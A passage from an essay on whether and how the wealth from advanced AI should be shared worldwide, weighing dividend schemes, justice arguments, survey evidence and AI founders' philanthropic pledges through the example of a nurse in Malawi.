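Yelizarova also suggests a bargain in which AI companies get broad copyright exemptions and the public gets an income. That would be a poor deal for authors, who would give up their rights for the same payment as everyone else. And if American courts keep allowing companies to train models on legally purchased books, the companies will have less reason to bargain.

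*How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*, by the campaign group Equal Right, proposes a similar fund with more sources of revenue, including a tax on AI chips and a levy of 10% to 15% on AI developers' revenue above $1 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $108 billion a year, so the levy would raise between $10.6 billion and $15.9 billion a year from them. That is less than $2 for each person in the world, and both companies were already making operating losses that quarter.

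### What exists so far

The Foresight Institute's summary estimated that setting up the legal bodies would cost around 100k if lawyers worked for free and the fund started empty. A prototype would take a year, and anything more sophisticated would take more than five. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

Since then the Windfall Trust has mainly worked on policy. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a policy accelerator that helps governments and societies prepare for AI's economic effects. The trust publishes a catalogue of policy proposals. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* describes the catalogue as a starting point for governments that have no plan. In July 2026 the trust helped bring 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington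 to discuss two possible futures, according to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*.

In August the Trust also won one of 14 grants that OpenAI awarded for policy research. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that the money will support working groups in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and another on international coordination. The 14 projects together receive $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's services.

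The Trust does not appear to have opened a fund, signed up an AI company or paid a dividend to anyone. It also doesn't seem to have published a method for identifying and paying people, although the Future of Life Institute said it was researching "payout algorithms".

### How much each person would receive

In the Windfall Clause's main example, a company with $5 trillion in profits in 2060 owes $488 billion. The world will probably have about 10 billion people by then, so an equal dividend would be about $49 per person a year, in 2010 dollars. That is roughly what Malawi now produces per person in a month, but most people in rich countries would barely notice it.

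Paying everyone $1,000 a year would cost $10 trillion, or 3.7% of the world output assumed in that example. Under the Clause's illustrative brackets, a single company would owe that much only if its profits reached about $37 trillion, or 14% of world output. If each company made $5 trillion in profit, it would take more than twenty of them to raise the same amount.

These figures assume that the fund pays out everything it receives. A permanent fund that spent 5% of its value each year would need $200 trillion, or 1.7 times the world's current annual output, to pay everyone $1,000 a year. If it received $488 billion a year, earned 5% above inflation and paid nobody in the meantime, it would take 63 years to reach that size, and the nurse would have died by then.

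Starting with the poorest makes a small fund much more useful. The same $488 billion would give the poorest billion people $488 each, or $1.34 a day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a World Bank figure that one in ten people now live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. An extra $1.34 a day would greatly increase their income.

### Everyone's claim to benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. This Central Claim, as they call it, covers only technology that could transform many parts of life and create enormous value. To benefit materially, people must actually get something from the technology, so an opportunity they can't use would not be enough. Under the claim, inventors and investors may receive more than other people, as long as they don't keep all the benefits.

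Apart from the argument from shared knowledge, four arguments support the claim, and they differ in whom they help and for how long:

| Argument | Whom it helps | When the claim ends | Who has the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human rights | People who cannot meet their basic needs | When they can meet them | States first, then others with the capacity to help |
| Beneficence | Anyone who could gain | When the cost is too high for the good it does | Anyone who can do great good at small cost |
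| Luck of birthplace | People with worse prospects because of where they were born | When prospects no longer depend on birthplace | States, and on some views companies and individuals too |
| Unjust economic institutions | People whom the rules of the world economy treat unjustly | When the rules are just | Rich states and the main beneficiaries first, then others who take part |

The argument from human rights has some support in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. The article gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, but it also protects the material interests of inventors, so an AI company could cite it too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower set of rights to things such as food, health care and education. They think that if a drug is the only way to stop an epidemic, the people who need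 it have a claim that overrides its owner's exclusive control. So far, AI is rarely the only way to meet people's needs, but they argue that it could still be the best feasible way, which is a looser test. They also argue that this test would become easier to pass as AI spread.

This argument applies only until people's basic needs are met, but the standard for meeting them may rise. What counts as adequate health care depends partly on what medicine can do, so if AI made early cancer diagnosis cheap, everyone might have a claim to it. Many of the nurse's patients probably have a claim of this kind now, though the nurse herself, who has a salary, may not.

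The governments of people in need have the first duty to help them. When those governments can't or won't, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the duty falls on whoever can act, which could include an AI company. The company would then owe help because it can give it, whether or not it contributed to the need. Its duty would therefore depend on how much others are doing, and it could fairly ask why it should make up for rich governments that do nothing.

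The argument from beneficence has a demanding version, in which everyone must always do whatever produces the most good, and a moderate version, in which people should do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice from them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer the moderate version because more people can accept it. It covers every kind of benefit, not only basic needs.

It is hard to decide what counts as a small sacrifice. Building a leading AI model is expensive and takes years of work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the sacrifice is small compared with the good that sharing would do. But by that measure almost any sacrifice by a rich person is small, so the moderate version starts to look like the demanding one. The philosopher Richard Miller holds instead that the size of the sacrifice matters in itself. Giving away a tenth of a $5 trillion profit would fairly easily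 count as a small sacrifice on either view. Still, even if refusing to share would be wrong, that would not mean the company had kept something that belonged to the nurse.

The argument from birthplace is an international version of luck egalitarianism. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country, and no child chose where to be born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the argument assumes little about history, since it works whatever caused the difference. They also describe it as universal, which is true only in the sense that it applies wherever birthplace makes people's prospects unequal, since it gives someone born in Norway no claim.

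Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give two good reasons to start correcting this by redistributing the benefits of AI rather than wealth in general. They argue that technology has an unusually large effect on a country's prospects, and that rich countries are not making the transfers that might otherwise correct the problem.

The argument from economic institutions connects the nurse to AI companies more directly, because they all take part in the same world economy. People cooperate in it on a huge scale, states enforce its rules with sanctions, and it shapes the lives of people who never agreed to it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider some of these rules unjust. Trade agreements often protect industries in rich countries while exposing those in poor countries to competition. Whoever controls a government may sell the country's natural resources, even if they seized power by force. Multinational companies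 often face little liability for harm they do abroad.

On this view, those who benefit most from these rules should do the most to put things right. Iris Marion Young thought that everyone who helps sustain an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it. On this reasoning, AI companies have a duty even if they never broke a rule. However, economists disagree about how much of world poverty comes from global rules and how much from bad government in poor countries. If the rules are the problem, changing them would also be a more direct remedy than paying a dividend.

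None of these four arguments leads naturally to an equal payment for everyone. The arguments from human rights and birthplace favour people who are worse off, as do most accounts of what would make the world economy just. The argument from beneficence usually does too, because an extra $49 does far more good in Malawi than in Norway. The Windfall Trust's plan to pay the poorest first therefore fits these arguments better than its eventual aim of paying everybody.

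### Whether the benefit has to be cash

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the form of sharing open. They mention free or subsidised AI services, help with computing infrastructure, applications for places that markets have neglected, and redistribution of profits. They see some advantages in sharing technology over giving foreign aid, which often comes with conditions.

Researchers who study international sharing treat cash as one option among several. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to AI and the profits from it. In a proposal published by the Windfall Trust, Klinova, who works on AI for development at the United Nations, calls for a large effort to build AI for the needs of lower-income countries, together with the people who will use it. Klinova presents this effort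 as a complement to sharing wealth.

Cash lets the nurse decide what she needs. If a company could give her $49 worth of its own service instead, it would also be tempted to overstate what the service is worth. But $49 can't buy her a reliable power supply or a model that works in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, while a company or government could provide those for the whole country.

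### Whether distributive justice stops at the border

A more basic objection is that Americans and Malawians don't owe each other equality at all. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this view in a 2005 article on global justice. He accepted that everyone owes some help to people facing starvation or an early death from preventable disease, but he thought people owe equality only to fellow members of a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws it makes in their name, so each citizen is partly responsible for those laws. She may therefore demand to know why they leave her worse off than others. Nobody makes the rules of the world economy in the nurse's name, so on Nagel's view she can demand this justification from her own government but not from Americans.

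Rawls also argued for much less than global equality. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that richer societies must help poorer ones until the poorer ones can run decent institutions of their own, and that the duty then ends. He imagined two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second. An American might make the same argument against taxing a country that invested heavily in AI.

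The example doesn't fit the nurse's case very well. Malawi did not start from the same point as the United States, and the nurse was not alive when either country made most of the choices that shaped its economy. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney reject Rawls's limit and argue that much the same principles should apply between countries as within them.

Nagel's argument is harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on who deserves what. One reply is that states also use force against outsiders. American export controls limit which countries can buy the most advanced AI chips, and immigration law keeps the nurse from moving to California for a higher wage. Nagel would say that force alone is not enough to create duties of justice, because the United States doesn't claim to act in her name. But it seems odd for a government to owe people less of an explanation because it never consulted them.

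Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that global institutions create duties that go beyond emergency aid but fall short of the equality citizens owe one another. Abizadeh suggests that if justice requires shared institutions, their absence may be a reason to build them rather than an excuse for owing nothing.

Nagel's limit applies only to claims for a fairer distribution, so the nurse could still have other claims. If a company promised to pay her, injured her or endangered her without good reason, she would have a claim against it whichever state she belonged to. Even on Nagel's view, her poorest patients have a claim to help with basic needs. But his view rules out her demand for a larger share merely because other people are much richer, so a global dividend well above the level of basic needs would have to rest mostly on some other argument.

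### Governments, identification and taxes

A fund that pays people directly could bypass corrupt ministries, but not governments. Phone networks and banks need government licences, and officials can demand a share of the money or pressure recipients for their votes. A government might also spend less on people who receive a dividend. If it cut health care spending by $30 for each person who received $49, each person would gain only $19.

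The fund would also have to identify its beneficiaries. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and they are probably among the poorest. The nurse would be easy to find, since Malawi registered most of its adults for a national identity card in 2017. In 2020 Togo sent emergency payments to people's mobile phones and used its voter register to check who they were. This was quick, but it could miss anyone without a phone or a voter card.

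Biometric checks could stop people from collecting twice. World, a project that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that each is a different person, but Kenya suspended the project's registrations in 2023 over privacy concerns. Administrative costs also matter when payments are small. If identifying and paying each person cost $5 a year, that would use up about a tenth of a $49 dividend.

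The country where a company is based can also tax its profits before the fund gets anything. At the federal rate of 21%, the United States would collect $1.05 trillion from a company with $5 trillion in profits, more than twice what the Clause would bring the whole world. If the fund owned American shares, its tax would also depend on its location, because the United States normally withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreign shareholders and a Guernsey trust might have no treaty to lower that rate. Political rivalry adds to the problem. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that competition between the United States and China already influences which countries benefit from AI.

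A compromise would let the host country keep most of the revenue. CNRS News' *Citizens of the world on the same wavelength* reports on an international survey in which the median respondent would give 30% of a global tax on millionaires to low-income countries and leave the rest with the states that collected it. If the United States split its $1.05 trillion this way, low-income countries would receive $315 billion, or about $450 for each of their roughly 700 million current inhabitants. The nurse would get far more than from an equal dividend out of the Windfall Clause, provided that the money reached her.

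### What people in 64 countries said

The Windfall Trust has also asked people what they want, through the eighth round of a survey called Global Dialogues. It worked on this round with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can take part in decisions about AI. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports answers from 1,041 people in 64 countries. Simpson, who compares the results with government AI strategies, dates the survey to February 2026 but counts 1,023 people in 62 countries. Participants answered questions and voted on reasons that other participants had written.

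Asked about a future in which AI did most tasks, 52% of respondents preferred a society that guaranteed everyone a job with shorter hours and better conditions, and 39% preferred one that guaranteed an income. Those who chose jobs often mentioned purpose and social connection. Only 26.6% thought their current job met their own definition of a good one. A dividend may therefore replace the wages people lose with their jobs, but not what they valued most about the work.

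If AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents wanted free public services for their own community, and only 10% wanted cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people, and only 9% wanted it to give grants to governments or improve public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. That would fit the other answers, since 56% distrusted their government and 48.7% named corruption as a concern about an AI fund, more than named any other problem.

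Respondents mostly agreed with the Windfall Trust about whom to help first. If money were short, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. Once a fund had reached global scale, 69% would prefer to have a large representative council run it. For choosing the council's members, 48% favored selection for expertise, 34% election and 11% appointment by governments. The first option leaves open who would choose the experts.

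The survey also asked why anyone should share the benefits of AI. The most common answer, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data. Job losses came first in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and more clearly in the Middle East and North Africa, at 50%. The two most common reasons support different schemes. Compensation would go to workers who lost their jobs and could end when they found new ones, whereas a return on shared knowledge would go to everyone and have no obvious end date.

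The Collective Intelligence Project stresses that this was a structured dialogue and not a representative poll. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and all of them had reliable internet access. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how far the seven earlier rounds were from matching the world's population. If *p* is a group's share of the sample and *q* is its share of the population, the index is

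1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

where the sum covers every group. A perfect match scores 1. When Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together, the rounds averaged 0.34, so about 66% of each sample would have had to belong to different groups to match the world. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people would score only about 0.79, because there are so many groups. Looking at countries alone, the average was 0.60.

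Researchers can give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, but they can't do this for a group with no members in the sample. This sample left out everyone without internet access, and many of them would be among the first to receive the dividend.

Even a perfect sample would not settle what justice requires. If 46% of the world thinks that shared knowledge creates a debt, that doesn't answer the objection that nobody alive created most of that knowledge. As with Sanders's tax, most people would also gain from the dividend, so their support may partly reflect self-interest. The preference for starting with the poorest regions is better evidence of what people think is fair, because people elsewhere would wait longer for their own share. But the money was imaginary, and people are often more generous with imaginary money than with real money.

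Better evidence would show whether voters in rich countries are willing to pay, and a little such evidence exists. Researchers have tested support for a similar dividend, an equal cash payment to everyone in the world funded by a worldwide carbon price. According to CNRS News, a hypothetical progressive candidate who backed the plan would not lose a significant number of votes in any of the countries studied, and could gain 11% of voting intentions in France. This suggests that a global dividend need not be politically hopeless, though voter support doesn't establish whether anyone has a right to one.

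Opinion matters more on questions that justice doesn't settle. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments don't determine whether the nurse should get cash or a better hospital, and her preference is a good reason to choose between them. In the survey, people in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely than those in any other region to favour AI tools for their communities, but only 19% did. A fund guided by such answers might pay cash in one place and build clinics in another, but it would first have to ask people who don't answer online surveys.

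## Giving by AI founders and foundations

The people and charities that own shares in AI companies have promised to give away large sums, though no fund pays a dividend to the whole world yet. At the listing price of $83 a share, the commitments by Anthropic, its founders and its staff come to about $248 billion. Divided equally, that would give every person in the world a single payment of about $30. But the donors haven't promised to divide it equally, and the nurse in Malawi has no right to any of it.

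### What AI donors have promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation, which got its stake when OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns, is now the largest American charity by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, lists $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares.

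The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's dangers. It did not say how quickly it would spend the money (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the board's chair, Taylor, announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, only some of which counts towards the $25 billion. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026).

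At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would take at least 25 years to spend the $25 billion. American law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets annually, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. It has no such minimum because it isn't legally a private foundation.

Anthropic's giving has three parts, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes:

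- The company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. It has not said when the fund will start paying out. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by a set amount.
- About half the staff take part in a donation programme and have pledged shares worth some $23 billion. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for one for newer employees. At $95 a share, the matching shares would be worth about $53 billion.
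- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's stock market filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the founders' pledge worth about $21 billion in total. The pledge is now worth more than five times as much, but the founders can still withdraw it.

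Some other AI investors and founders have made commitments. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). In 2024, Altman and his husband signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Elon Musk's foundation has about $16 billion, but Fortune reported in November 2026 that most of its 2025 giving went to another Musk nonprofit.

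| Donor | Promise | Does it bind the donor? | Who chooses the recipients? | Main tax relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no deadline | The law ties its assets to its charitable purpose, but not to this amount | Its board | Exemption as a charity |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares | Doubtful, since Anthropic owns the fund | Anthropic | A deduction when money goes to charity, if Anthropic has taxable income |
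| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their shares | No | Each founder | No capital gains tax on donated shares, and an income tax deduction |
| Anthropic's staff | About $23 billion of shares, plus the company's match | Yes, once a charity holds the shares | Mostly the staff | The same as for founders |
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Their Anthropic stake | Yes, since a nonprofit already owns it | The nonprofit | Probably the same as for founders |
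| Altman | At least half of his wealth | No | Altman | The same as for founders, when he gives |

Many employees use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. Donors get the tax relief immediately and cannot take the money back, but they can wait as long as they like before recommending where it should go. So a large, binding gift can sit in an account for years before it reaches anyone who needs it.

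### Whether a gift can pay a debt

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant asked whether a rich man's help to the needy deserves to be called beneficence. He thought that people mostly have the means to give because an unjust government has favoured them over others, and that the resulting inequality leaves others needing help. The rich man may then only be returning what he gained through injustice, in which case he has little reason to feel proud.

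Kant was describing wealth in general and did not claim that every fortune came from injustice. Applying his question to an AI founder means returning to the grounds for sharing. If the founder's wealth depends partly on unfair trade rules or exposing people to danger without their consent, part of the gift may be overdue payment. Someone who thinks she earned it all fairly will reject that premise.

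In a 2016 essay on philanthropy and reparative justice, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli uses a similar premise to argue against donor discretion. She holds that in an unjust society, many rich people have wealth they would not be entitled to under just institutions, while others go without services the state should have provided. She concludes that giving is a way to repair this injustice, and that donors may not simply choose the causes they like best, just as a debtor may not choose whom to repay.

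Suppose a founder has $20 billion, of which $12 billion should have gone to other people, and she gives away $16 billion. On Cordelli's argument, she has free choice over only $4 billion of the gift. If she gives all $16 billion to her old university, the gift is generous, but she still owes $12 billion to other people and has only $4 billion left to pay them.

The argument doesn't establish the $12 billion figure, and the earlier cases show how much people can disagree about such a figure. A libertarian may put it at zero. O'Keefe and colleagues avoided the question when they described signing the Windfall Clause as going beyond duty. But a founder can know that her discretion over the gift may be limited without knowing the exact amount.

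A founder who fully accepts Cordelli's argument must still make some choices, because no court or tax authority has worked out what she owes to each person. She can make them as a trustee would, by asking who has lost most from the injustice rather than which project she would most enjoy funding. The nurse's patients would have a good chance of receiving money under that test.

Some gifts so far have gone to the wrong places if they were meant to pay what AI companies owe the world. Anthropic has pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme. One of its founders plans to donate to American children's Trump Accounts, according to AsiaOne. These gifts are fine as generosity, but they do not reduce any debt to people in Malawi.

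A voluntary payment can meet a claim of justice if it gives the right person the right amount. If an AI company owes a nurse $50 and sends her $50, she has received what she is owed, even if the company calls it a gift. But if the company sees the payment as a gift, it might expect gratitude, or send nothing next year because it thinks it has been generous enough. The nurse needs the company to accept that she may insist on payment, and it has not accepted this if it keeps the power to stop.

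### Foundations, tax relief and democracy

Another objection applies even if every founder deserves her fortune. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations fit badly in a democracy because they let rich people direct public affairs without answering to anyone. Companies answer to customers and politicians answer to voters, but a foundation has neither, and the organisations it funds have good reason not to criticise it.

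A further difficulty is that nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares. The Foundation plans to fund independent testing of AI models and help develop industry safety standards, but strict standards could reduce the value of those shares. It may handle this conflict well, and in September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, had joined its board. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reports that leaders of other nonprofits worry about the Foundation's independence and accountability.

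Reich also objects that the public helps pay for private choices through tax relief. Anthropic's founders paid very little for their shares, so if they sold $112 billion worth, nearly all of it would be taxable gain. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, they would owe about $26.7 billion, or $78 for each American. They owe none of this tax on shares they give to charity. They can also deduct the value of the gifts from their taxable income, usually up to 30% of that income each year, or 20% for gifts to a private foundation.

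The government might not have collected the $26.7 billion even without the gifts, since the founders might have kept their shares. But when the founders give, they decide how to use money that includes a public subsidy, and American taxpayers can reasonably want a say in that.

The nurse may see it differently, because taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. She would gain if a founder gave the money to African hospitals instead. Reich's objection therefore supports American voters' demand for control more than it supports the nurse's claim to a share.

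### The same money as grants and as a right

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), the political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even generous and effective giving can create hierarchy between donors and recipients, because donors put their own judgement in place of the recipients'. A donor who pays for a school may also decide what it teaches. Parents who depend on the money may have to accept this, even though they would never have voted to give the donor that power.

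Suppose an AI fortune provides $1.1 billion a year for Malawi, which has about 22 million people. A foundation could spend the money on grants, or each person could receive $50 a year by right, about a twelfth of the country's yearly output per person.

If the foundation makes grants, the nurse's hospital has to apply and describe its needs in a way that appeals to the foundation's staff, and it may well fail. The OpenAI Foundation received nearly 3,000 applications for its first community fund and chose 208 organisations in the main round, or about 7%, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. If the hospital succeeds, it might get $500,000 for equipment, which would help the nurse and her patients far more than $50 each would. If it fails, it has lost nothing it was entitled to, and the foundation owes it no explanation.

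If the nurse has a right to $50, she only has to prove who she is. She can spend the money on a school uniform or give it to her brother, and she can criticise the payer in a newspaper without risking next year's payment.

| | Grant programme | Equal payment by right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides who gets the money? | The foundation's board and staff | A public rule that covers everyone |
| Who decides how to spend it? | The foundation and the successful applicants | Each recipient |
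| Who can complain about getting nothing? | Applicants can complain, but have no claim to a grant | Anyone the payer leaves out can demand payment |
| What happens if the donor changes course? | The foundation honours existing grants and then stops | The payer owes the money until someone with authority changes the rule |

Donors can change course quickly. The OpenAI Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to Slashdot, and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Its board could cut the giving just as freely. A legal right to a share offers less protection if politicians can easily change the rule, as they did in Alaska, but they at least have to make the cut in public and apply it to everyone.

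A grant programme can give recipients more freedom without giving them a right to the money. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 American nonprofits. According to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), they may spend the money as they like and use any company's AI tools, or none. Anthropic's Claude Corps places early-career workers at nonprofits and gives each host $10,000 and free credits for Anthropic's own model, Fortune (2026) reports. The credits may be very useful, but they also encourage hosts to depend on the donor's product, so Saunders-Hastings's objection is weaker against the OpenAI grants than against Claude Corps. In both programmes the donor still chooses the recipients, and the OpenAI grants went only to organisations in 35 states and Washington, D.C.

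Donors can also give cash without entitling recipients to it. The charity GiveDirectly sends money to poor households in several African countries and lets them decide how to use it. This avoids most of the paternalism, but a family that gets nothing next year has no claim against the charity.

### What donors can do that governments don't

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called it "cynical and nihilistic" to view philanthropy as always fraudulent or useless, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Reich and Saunders-Hastings don't hold that view, and there is a considerable case in defence of large donors.

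Donors can spend money wherever it does the most good, while elected governments spend most of theirs at home. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top recommendations save a life for roughly $5,000. At that price, spending $50 million of the $1.1 billion for Malawi on malaria programmes would save about 10,000 lives. Splitting that money equally as cash would give each Malawian $2.27. The nurse, who has probably watched children die of malaria, is unlikely to prefer the cash.

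Private donors can also fund work that governments consider too controversial. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick, an American heiress, paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill when the government would not. Reich himself thinks foundations can be justified in a democracy if they run long experiments that voters and companies are too impatient to support, so that the public can later adopt what works.

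Finally, donors can act before governments have decided that a problem exists. Coefficient Giving, which Tuna and Moskovitz founded, was funding AI safety research years before any government had an AI safety institute. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also helped fund the report that proposed the Windfall Clause. In health research, the OpenAI Foundation is now supporting more than $125 million in grants for open scientific datasets. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) says that no single institution may have enough reason to fund them. Researchers in Malawi could use this data, and an equal cash payment would probably not have produced it.

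These advantages apply more to the best donors than to donors in general. Only around 6% of American giving goes to international causes. Donors may also be slow to give. In the Associated Press story that AsiaOne republished, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. Someone who defends private giving because it can save a life for $5,000 should also object when a donor leaves the money unspent for twenty years.

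Effectiveness also doesn't settle who owns the money. If each Malawian already had a right to $50, a foundation that funded malaria programmes from that money would be taking $2.27 from each of them without asking, though most might have agreed. If they had no such right, the foundation could use the money to save lives, and probably ought to. The case for donor discretion is therefore much stronger when the money really belonged to the donor.

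### Binding pledges, independent boards and citizens' assemblies

A donor could give up some control and keep many of these advantages. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted any body that distributed a windfall to be effective, free of improper influence, politically legitimate and acceptable to the AI companies. No single reform of private giving meets all four requirements, but some come closer than others.

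The easiest reform is to make pledges binding. The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, found in 2025 that only 8 of 22 deceased signatories of the Giving Pledge had given away half their wealth. Anthropic's founders could sign an enforceable pledge to a named charity now and transfer the shares when the sale restrictions end. They would keep their influence over the company, because a founder can give away 98% of her shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' controlling votes (Sataua 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A binding pledge would ensure the money goes to charity, but the founders could still choose a charity that spends nothing in Africa.

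An independent board would limit that choice. If the OpenAI Foundation's directors had no connection to the company, they could sell shares or fund its critics more freely. But an independent board usually chooses its own successors, so it may answer to nobody. Reserving seats for people from the places where a foundation works would give recipients some influence, though they would have no way to remove a director who claimed to represent them.

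Letting ordinary citizens choose the recipients is a bigger change. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress who thought the state should have taxed her inheritance, let 50 residents of Austria decide how to give away €25 million and kept no veto over their choices. The organisers invited 10,000 people at random and picked a group that reflected the population. The members met over several weekends, heard from experts and divided the money among 77 organisations.

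An assembly like this answers much of Saunders-Hastings's objection, because the donor no longer judges the recipients. It might also choose well, since its members have time to compare a malaria programme with a small cash payment. It is less clear whether an assembly could handle $112 billion, which would attract intense lobbying. Its members would also have to come from the right population. Fifty Americans would probably favour American causes, while an assembly for the whole world would need translators and a way to include people without internet access. A global assembly is possible, since 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world met to discuss climate change in 2021, but they had no money to distribute.

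The donor would still decide whether to hold an assembly, how much money to give it and whether to hold another. If Anthropic's founders held one for Malawi, the nurse would have the same chance as any other adult of being selected. But if the members spent everything on roads, she could not demand her $50. She could do so only if the founders put the money into a trust that named every Malawian as a beneficiary with a fixed share, and the founders would then no longer own the money.
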